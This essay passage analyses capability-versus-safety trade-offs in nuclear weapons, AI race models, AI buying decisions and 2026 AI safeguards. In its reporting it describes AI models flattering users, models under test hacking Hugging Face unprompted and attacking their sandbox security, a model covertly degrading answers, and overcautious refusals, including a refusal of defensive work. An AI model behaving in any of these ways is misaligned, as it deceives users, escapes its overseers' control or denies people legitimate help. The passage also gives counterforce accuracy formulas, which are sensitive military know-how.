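Nuclear weapons went through a similar change. Their designers at first pursued higher *yield*, the energy an explosion releases. The table combines figures from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994) with warhead counts for 1967 and 1989 from a government fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). One megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.

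| Year | Total yield (megatons) | US warheads | Average yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 17,546 | 5,543 | 3.2 |
| 1960 | 20,491 | 18,638 | 1.1 |
| 1967 | 12,786 | 31,255 | 0.41 |
| 1989 | 4,743 | 22,217 | 0.21 |

Accuracy matters more than yield against a small, strongly built target such as an underground missile silo. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, gives a common measure of a warhead's effect on such targets:

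K = Y^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

Y is the yield, and CEP, or *circular error probable*, is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. A blast spreads in all directions, so its destructive radius grows with the cube root of its yield, and the area it destroys with the two-thirds power. Dividing by CEP² compares that area with the area over which the warheads scatter. Halving the CEP multiplies K by four, which would otherwise require eight times the yield.

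In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) calculated that a reliable 550-kiloton Soviet warhead with a CEP of 250 metres had a 63 per cent chance of destroying an American silo. The warhead had to land within about 300 metres of the silo to destroy it. Halving the CEP to 125 metres would raise the chance to 98 per cent, or allow a warhead of only 69 kilotons to have the original 63 per cent chance.

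Better accuracy explains only part of the fall in yields. The average yield fell fastest between 1957 and 1967, when missiles were still inaccurate and the United States was adding thousands of smaller weapons. Designers also wanted light warheads so that one missile could attack several targets. Eight small warheads can destroy twice the area that one large warhead with the same total yield can.

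Greater accuracy did not always lead to lower yields, either. Von Hippel (2023), in *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?*, puts the average American yield at about 200 kilotons since the 1970s, although missiles have become more accurate. He cites the weapons designer Steven Younger, who thought about 10 kilotons would be enough for 90 per cent of the targets that still required a nuclear weapon, but found no political support for reducing yields.

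Accurate weapons may also make war more likely. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead will destroy a hardened silo has risen from about 9 per cent to about 90 per cent. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that a country may now be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them, though they concede that many countries could protect their weapons better, given time. Bunn and Tsipis thought in 1983 that such attacks were much less certain to succeed than simple calculations implied, because many missiles might miss in the same direction or one explosion might disable the next warhead. But a government that fears losing its weapons has more reason to use them first, even if each warhead is smaller.

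### A model of a dangerous race

Rivals may also try to win by neglecting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

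A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures *enmity*. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds d to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it d/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

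s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is then less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by being careless.

The table shows the risk of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
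| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Adding teams usually brings the top two closer together, which lowers the leader's safety level. But extra teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and µ is high, because then only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

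These results depend on the assumptions that safety always slows a team down, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the race happens once. If customers preferred safer products, cutting safety might not help a team win. If several teams could cause disasters, the risk would be higher than the model implies.

The effect of information may reverse if rivals can respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. They can race forever only if the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. In a single race, a close rival learns from information that it can win by taking a little more risk, but in a longer race, information can also reassure each firm that the other is holding back.

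People do not necessarily behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 per cent. Participants who had fallen behind chose it more often. A large lead might therefore let the leader be careful while making its rival more reckless. But participants in an experiment have much less to lose than a company or a government.

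### How cheaper safety can increase risk

Robert Trager, who studies international relations, and several co-authors have examined how making safety easier to achieve can lead competitors to take more risk. An invented example with the same payoffs as before shows how this could happen. Two equal teams can each work carefully or fast. If both work at the same pace, each wins half the time. Otherwise, the faster team wins. Enmity is 0.6, so a team receives 0.4 when its rival succeeds.

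At first, careful work carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and fast work 40 per cent. If both teams are careful, each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, where 0.7 is the average of the payoffs for winning (1) and losing (0.4). A team that speeds up alone will win the race, but its expected payoff is only 0.60, so neither has a reason to speed up.

Now suppose that a discovery halves both risks with no drawback. Two careful teams can each expect 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.67, but a team that speeds up alone can expect 0.80. Both therefore speed up. The risk of disaster is then 20 per cent, up from 10 per cent before the discovery, and each team can expect only 0.56, which is less than before.

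Drivers may offset part of the benefit of a safer car, but here the teams end up less safe than before because each must keep up with the other. This happens only if the discovery makes racing worthwhile but leaves it fairly dangerous. If it had cut the risk of fast work to 5 per cent, both teams could have raced and still been safer than before.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Trager and his co-authors find that the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on whether extra computing power improves safety or performance faster. Subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often helps, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can often make things worse, perhaps because it makes the race closer without giving the careful developer a secure lead.

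### Agreements that rivals could check

Rivals can avoid a race by agreeing on limits, but each must expect to catch the other cheating soon enough. Suppose an agreement would last ten years, and each year of it is worth 1 more to each side than a year of racing. A side that cheats secretly gains another 3 a year until the other side notices and the agreement ends. If it is caught after one year, it gains 3 but loses nine years of benefits, worth 9. If it is caught after three years, it gains 9 and loses 7. If three years are enough to win the race, the threat of ending the agreement will not deter cheating.

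In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Each ship took years to build and was hard to hide, so rivals could count them. Weight was harder to check, and some navies later built ships heavier than they admitted. The treaty also shifted the competition to cruisers, which navies built up to the permitted size. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

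In 1963, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect most of these tests from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which both could count by satellite, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added more. It also did not limit accuracy, which satellites could not photograph. Later treaties also limited warheads and allowed inspectors to visit missile bases. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026.

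Companies have made similar agreements. From about 1989 to 2004, Japanese carmakers had an agreement not to advertise more than 280 horsepower for any car sold in Japan. Anyone could check the advertised figure in a brochure, but some of the engines reportedly produced considerably more power.

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it. Inspections would have helped but might not have been enough, because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. An inspector may therefore have to find out what the staff intend to do with it.

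## What AI buyers accept less capability for

AI developers may feel they have to race their rivals, but their customers can choose a cheaper, faster or friendlier model over the most capable one. Software developers give a lot of work to cheap models but still spend most of their money on expensive ones. Casual users seem to care more about a model's speed and manner.

### What the last few points cost

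Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines each model's results on several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a score called the Intelligence Index. It also calculates the average cost per task at current prices. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
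|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z AI | 28 | $0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 | $0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |

The first three models in the table lie inside the trade-off curve, because Ember scores at least as well and costs less. Wonder scores 8 points higher than Ember but costs about 50 times as much. Whether the higher score is worth the price depends on the work. Ember and Wonder did equally well on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, so a firm with only that kind of work would gain nothing by paying for Wonder.

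Near the top of the index, small gains can be expensive. In June 2026 The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 5.7 per cent higher than Anthropic's previous best model and cost twice as much to test.

Buyers can also trade capability against cost within a single model. *Reasoning models* work through a problem in writing before they answer, and customers can often set how much effort the model puts in. Developers charge by the *token*, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 produced 11 times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, while its score rose from 58 to 66. The final one-point gain in score raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. These scores come from an earlier version of the index and are not comparable with those in the table.

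### When the cheaper model is the better buy

Suppose a firm pays a person to check every result from an AI model, and to redo the job when the model fails. Let c be the model's charge, h the cost of checking, p the chance that the model succeeds and f the cost of redoing the job. The average cost of a finished job is:

c + h + (1 − p) × f

If both models need the same checking, the more expensive one is worth buying when its extra chance of success, multiplied by the cost of fixing a failure (f), exceeds its extra charge. Wonder costs $6.81 more per task than Ember. If it succeeds 10 percentage points more often, it is worth buying only when a failure costs more than $68 to fix, which is a little over an hour of somebody's time at $60 an hour.

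The next table applies the formula to two jobs. The model charges are the averages above, and the other figures are invented.

| | Reading an invoice | Fixing a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $1 | $5 |
| Cost of redoing a failed job | $5 | $60 |
| Ember's success rate | 95% | 60% |
| Wonder's success rate | 97% | 80% |
| **Average cost with Ember** | **$1.39** | $29.14 |
| **Average cost with Wonder** | $8.10 | $23.95 |
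| **Ember first, Wonder if it fails** | $1.69 | **$21.92** |

Ember is easily the better buy for invoices. For software faults, Wonder saves the firm more in labor costs than it adds in fees, but the firm does best by sending Wonder only the faults that Ember fails to fix. This assumes that Wonder can fix every fault that Ember can.

Meta also expects customers to use Ember alongside larger models. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Ember for work such as extracting data from documents, which AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps) repeat all day. Larger models would do the planning, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026).

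The case for the better model is stronger when checkers miss some mistakes. If they miss one failure in ten and each missed failure costs $1,000, Wonder's advantage over Ember on software faults grows from about $5 to $24.

The cheaper model becomes a better choice when repairs can be checked automatically at little cost. If a program can test each repair, the firm can run Ember three times for $0.42. Ember succeeds on 60 per cent of tries, so if failures were independent, at least one of the three attempts would succeed 94 per cent of the time. The true rate would be lower, because Ember will often fail again on a fault it has already failed to repair.

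A model that declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer is also easier to check. On a test of factual knowledge, Ember answered 21 per cent of the questions correctly, against 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5. But Ember declined to answer 64 per cent and got about 15 per cent wrong, while Haiku got about 23 per cent wrong, judging by the error rates that Artificial Analysis gives. A firm that looks up its facts elsewhere might prefer Ember even at the same price.

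### What software developers buy

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analyses OpenRouter's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 380 trillion tokens. By the end of the period, open models, which anyone can download and run, processed 48 per cent of the tokens but accounted for only 15 per cent of spending. Customers therefore paid about five times as much per token for closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run.

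Closed models are often more capable than open ones, but that explains only part of their higher price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models cost around 90 per cent less than closed models with the same benchmark score. They suggest that the benchmarks may miss some differences in capability, or that buyers worry about privacy and customer support. If buyers do worry about privacy and support, they are paying partly for things other than capability.

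Buyers on OpenRouter mostly use models that are less capable than the best available. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the Intelligence Index, which Demirer and colleagues report on a scale from 0 to 1, but 90 per cent of the tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The models used for programming scored 0.51 on average and those used for science 0.47, compared with 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation.

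The prices customers paid were a poor guide to how much a mistake would matter. They paid $1.40 per million tokens of input for search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher in search results, but only $0.16 for legal questions, where mistakes can have serious consequences.

Software developers move quickly to a better model when switching is easy. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed in February 2025.

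Customers are more loyal to companies than to models. Borri and colleagues ranked both by the money they received. Only about a third of the top ten models were still in the top ten 12 weeks later, compared with four-fifths of the top ten companies. A programmer can sometimes change models by editing a line of code, so an AI developer that falls behind can lose customers in weeks, whereas an airline may wait years for a better aircraft.

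OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's AI use, and many of its customers are young technology firms. Companies that buy directly from a developer may switch models less often. Demirer and colleagues also examined firms that used Microsoft's Azure service. More than half of these firms relied on a single model in any month, and most of those that used several still gave one of them over 90 per cent of their work.

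### Falling prices

The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen quickly. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the lowest price for a model comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, equivalent to halving every 2.4 months.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which are annual falls of 47 and 36 per cent. These rates are probably lower because Du tracked classes of model. As better models replace older ones in a class, its price falls more slowly than the price of a fixed level of capability.

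Prices can fall even faster for models close to the most capable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that the price of near-leading capability had fallen by half to two-thirds in eight days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04 a task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5.

Buyers have used much of this progress to get better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average list price of the tokens customers used stayed roughly constant during 2025, while the median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Borri and colleagues had data on what customers paid after discounts, and found that the average price per token fell by about 30 per cent during 2025 and by about half between January 2024 and April 2026.

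A thousandfold fall is about ten halvings, while the price customers paid halved only once. If the two figures are comparable, buyers took about nine-tenths of the progress as capability and one-tenth as lower prices. The exact split is uncertain, because the figures cover different periods and the thousandfold figure tracks only the cheapest models. Still, American car buyers made a similar choice when they took most of the progress up to 2006 as power and weight.

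It is less clear how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, a price cut increases total spending.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10 per cent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. This compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it is weak evidence of how much more a model would be used if its own price fell.

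Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same open model. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11, which means that a 10 per cent price cut raises use by about 12 per cent and spending by 1 per cent. But a company that cuts its price takes customers from others selling the same model, so the elasticity for the whole market must be lower. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends some requests to cheaper companies. When Borri and colleagues repeated the comparison with their more detailed data, they found no statistically significant effect of price.

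These studies measure how customers respond to price over days, but firms may take months to find uses for cheaper AI. Weekly use on OpenRouter grew more than a thousandfold between January 2024 and April 2026, far more than its customers' response to price could explain. New customers, better models and the spread of agents must account for much of the growth.

### When users prefer a quick answer

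Some buyers will pay for speed. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 5 that runs at about 2.5 times the normal speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Demirer and colleagues found that when a company on OpenRouter took 10 per cent longer to start answering, its usage fell by about 1 per cent.

ChatGPT's free users seem to have been less patient. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a *router*, software that decided whether to send each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. On 11 December OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, to reasoning. They now got answers from the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected a reasoning model.

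*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of a Wired report, reports that OpenAI rolled back the router because it had reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. In four months, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from less than 1 per cent to 7 per cent. The Decoder notes that the strongest reasoning models often took several minutes to answer, and that OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button for people who did not want to wait.

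Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interprets the change as a way to save money. Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router, which fits that explanation, but they may also have harder questions. OpenAI probably wanted both to save money and to keep free users, since slower answers cost it more and apparently made those users less likely to return.

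The change does not prove that free users prefer worse answers. Few of them had used reasoning models before the router, but some may not have known that they could. The fast model may also have answered many of their questions, such as requests for recipes, just as well. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said that GPT-5.2 Instant matched or beat its reasoning models on most safety tests, so faster answers were not necessarily less safe.

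### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users missed GPT-4o's warm, encouraging manner, and some described losing it as losing a friend. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Partially Rolls Back GPT-5, Restores GPT-4o for Subscribers*.

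Besides disliking GPT-5's manner, users complained that it was slow and made factual errors. The Decoder reports that the router did not always choose the most capable version, and that some users suspected OpenAI of steering them to cheaper models. These users wanted more capability, or at least more control over which model they got.

The people most attached to GPT-4o also seem to have been a small minority. OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and withdrew it from ChatGPT the following month. Free users could not choose GPT-4o by then, so the figure understates how many people might have wanted it.

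### How approval produces flattery

A model that users like may also mislead them. Developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. They use these judgements to train a second program that predicts which answers people will approve of, then adjust the chat model to produce answers that this program scores highly. This teaches the model to be accurate only to the extent that people notice and reward accuracy.

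Suppose a user's question contains a mistaken belief. An answer that corrects the mistake wins approval from 60 per cent of users, because some dislike being told that they are wrong. An answer that goes along with the mistake pleases everyone who does not spot the problem. If 30 per cent spot it, 70 per cent approve, and training favours the wrong answer. In general, if a is the share who approve of the correction and d the share who detect the error, training favours flattery whenever:

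d < 1 − a

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' ideas however bad they were, and withdrew it within days. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. In tests before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off.

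OpenAI has sometimes overridden users' choice of model. In September 2025 it began testing a system that switched users to a more careful model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions to 4o responses" among users (Willison, 2025).

Users' approval is a better guide to quality when they can check the answer. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone asking for advice about a relationship or a business idea may not learn for months whether it was good. Car buyers had a similar problem before anyone published crash ratings. If casual users cannot see which model is more accurate, developers competing for them have more reason to improve speed and manner.

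### Casual users and firms

Casual users may soon get little from more capable models, just as owners of old phones can still use most websites. A model that already writes a good birthday message or explains a recipe well can't improve much at those tasks. New uses could change this, particularly if agents become good enough to handle people's shopping or tax returns.

Firms that use AI for coding and research have more to gain from greater capability, because it lets them hand over longer and harder tasks. They may also feel they cannot fall behind competitors with better models. But even programmers give up some capability for lower prices and greater speed. They widely preferred Anthropic's models on OpenRouter until August 2025, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, fast model that quickly took a large share of coding work.

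American firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, reported spending $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Across all private firms, the 2026 figure would come to about $280 billion, although that probably includes much besides payments for AI models.

Most generative AI revenue probably comes from firms. In an interview published by excessreturnspod as *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. To account for half of that, about 230 million consumers would have had to pay $20 a month all year. OpenAI, which runs the most popular chatbot, reportedly did not expect to have that many paying subscribers until around 2030.

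AI companies depend on different buyers. OpenAI's finance chief said in 2024 that consumer subscriptions supplied about three-quarters of its revenue, while Anthropic said in 2025 that about 80 per cent of its revenue came from businesses. OpenAI therefore has more reason to care about its models' speed and manner, while Anthropic has more reason to care about how well its models code.

Advertising could strengthen this difference. OpenAI began testing ads for free and Go users in early 2026, and advertisers pay more when people use ChatGPT more often. But as long as firms provide most of the industry's revenue and keep buying better models, developers can afford to make models more capable even if casual users no longer need it.

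## What AI developers and governments limit for safety

Customers who choose a cheap or fast model give up capability for their own benefit. Developers and governments also limit capability to protect other people, such as the owners of computer networks that criminals want to break into. In 2026 they mostly did this by restricting what customers could do with the best models, while developers kept making those models more capable.

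### Measuring the alignment tax

Researchers can measure an alignment tax by testing the same model before and after safety training. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" made this comparison for training on human feedback, which taught the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model's average score on a set of multiple-choice exams was 73.7 per cent before the training and 74.0 per cent after, so there was no tax on that measure. However, after the training, the model's confidence in its answers was a less reliable guide to whether they were right.

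This kind of training can make a model more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained on human feedback to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The trained models did worse on some reading and translation tests, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text into the training. Most of the benefit probably came from learning to follow instructions, so this is weak evidence that learning to refuse requests also helps.

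Developers also put filters around a finished model, and they can measure the filters' drawbacks by switching them off. In early 2025 Anthropic tested *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. The classifiers cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 per cent. With them on, the model refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary users' requests and cost 24 per cent more to run.

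Safety measures can reduce performance much more in the subjects that a filter covers. Anthropic offers its most capable model to the public as Fable and to approved users as Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent on a coding test and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. The safeguards lowered the score by about a twelfth, even though a weaker model completed the cybersecurity tasks that they blocked.

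*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an even larger effect on the earlier Fable 5. Vals AI, a testing company, scored the model twice, once letting the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable refused and once counting every refusal as a failure. The two scores were almost the same on Vals AI's overall index, at 75.14 and 74.92 per cent, but on a test of graduate-level science they were 93.18 and 55.56 per cent. Opus must have supplied about 38 points of the higher science score.

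A single figure for the alignment tax can therefore mislead. A firm using Fable 5 for accounting would hardly have noticed the safeguards, but a biologist would often have received answers from the second-best model despite paying for the best one.

Some drawbacks of safety measures do not appear in test scores. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their requests and answers for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because letting Anthropic keep this data would have exposed its secret questions.

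### Models held back at release

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to sell openly, so it gave access only to selected organisations that could use the model to secure important software. About 150 received access and reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot.

A public version followed on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that, less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient to release a model of this class. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company's safeguards had since become strong enough. Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place when a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at *distillation*,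 which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. These substitutions occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

Anthropic knew that many of the blocked requests would be harmless, which is hard to avoid. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of a million requests are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will stop about 10,000 harmless requests. A stricter one that catches 99 but wrongly blocks 5 per cent will stop about 50,000. The stricter classifier therefore catches four more dangerous requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. If each of those costs a user 10 cents in lost quality, the price is about $1,000 for each additional dangerous request stopped, which is low if any of them could have led to a serious attack.

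The users burdened by the classifier are mostly not the people it protects, and they can switch to other AI models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic loosened the safeguards within three months. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. By August a retrained classifier had cut biology interventions by about 85 per cent. In September Anthropic reduced cybersecurity interventions per session by about 60 per cent.

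These changes were of two kinds. The biology classifier got better at distinguishing questions about blood tests from questions about viruses, so users gained capability with little or no loss of protection. In the terms used for aircraft, the trade-off curve moved outward. Part of the change in cybersecurity came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, which the earlier version would not do. This was a move along the curve, gaining capability at some added risk. Anthropic judged that risk acceptable and still blocked the model from writing attacks that use the flaws.

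Anthropic at first made Fable 5 give worse answers to people who asked how to build powerful AI models, and didn't tell them. After protests, the company made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Hidden limits are a particular problem for buyers, who can't tell whether the model is unable to do a task or has been stopped from doing it well.

Safeguards can also hinder defence. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model instead (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). The refusal led a legitimate user to switch to a less guarded model, and an attacker could have done the same.

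### Limits on use and limits on development

Anthropic restricted the use of the model, which it had already built, and the version with fewer safeguards kept its full abilities. OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face attack and limited development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused certain training for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra, while it isolated its training systems better and added monitoring. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

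OpenAI showed restraint by pausing, even though it had an obvious reason to do so. Its own models had just broken into another company, and OpenAI had taken a week to find out. It later lifted the pause, and work resumed.

Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's internal policy requires stronger safeguards at that level. The company released Astra on 3 September but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

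Very little of this steered development away from capability, which kept rising quickly. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent on a test of scientific research, against 24.7 per cent for Fable 5 about three months earlier. Safeguards may have lowered both scores, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. Developers did move some effort towards safety. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

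Safety also improved with capability. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Because these results compare two different models, they cannot show how much capability, if any, the safety training took away. But a company that wants to sell an agent to businesses has its own reasons to keep the agent within its instructions, much as airlines had their own reasons to prevent crashes.

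### Promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had once committed to pausing development and deployment if its models reached a level before the protections for it were ready.

Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive told Time magazine it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Time, the new policy promises a delay only if Anthropic's leaders think the company is ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe is significant. This resembles the race models described earlier, in which only a developer with a comfortable lead can be careful without being overtaken.

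Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, saw the decision as Anthropic giving up a "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. A more sympathetic reading is that the company withdrew a promise it could not have kept. If a company that stopped alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead, stopping might not make anyone safer. But that argument depends on how far ahead rivals would get. OpenAI showed a few months later that a company loses little by pausing for two weeks, but it could lose most of its customers if it paused for a year.

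Governments make a similar argument when they decline to regulate. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that a lead gained by dropping safeguards would not last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This weakens the case for giving up safety to get ahead, but it doesn't remove the fear of falling behind, because when rivals are close, any that slows down alone can expect to lose its place quickly.

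Criticism of Anthropic grew as it prepared to go public. In September a researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also pointed to its scaling policy, which by then no longer contained the original promise to pause.

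On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the abandoned promise as evidence and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can filter its products more strictly than its rivals do and still help to speed up the race.

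### An American ban that lasted 18 days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government voluntary access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order did not require licences or safety tests and gave the government no veto over releases.

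Ten days later the government in effect vetoed one anyway. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The Commerce Department then invoked export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government had caused the suspension of general access to a model.

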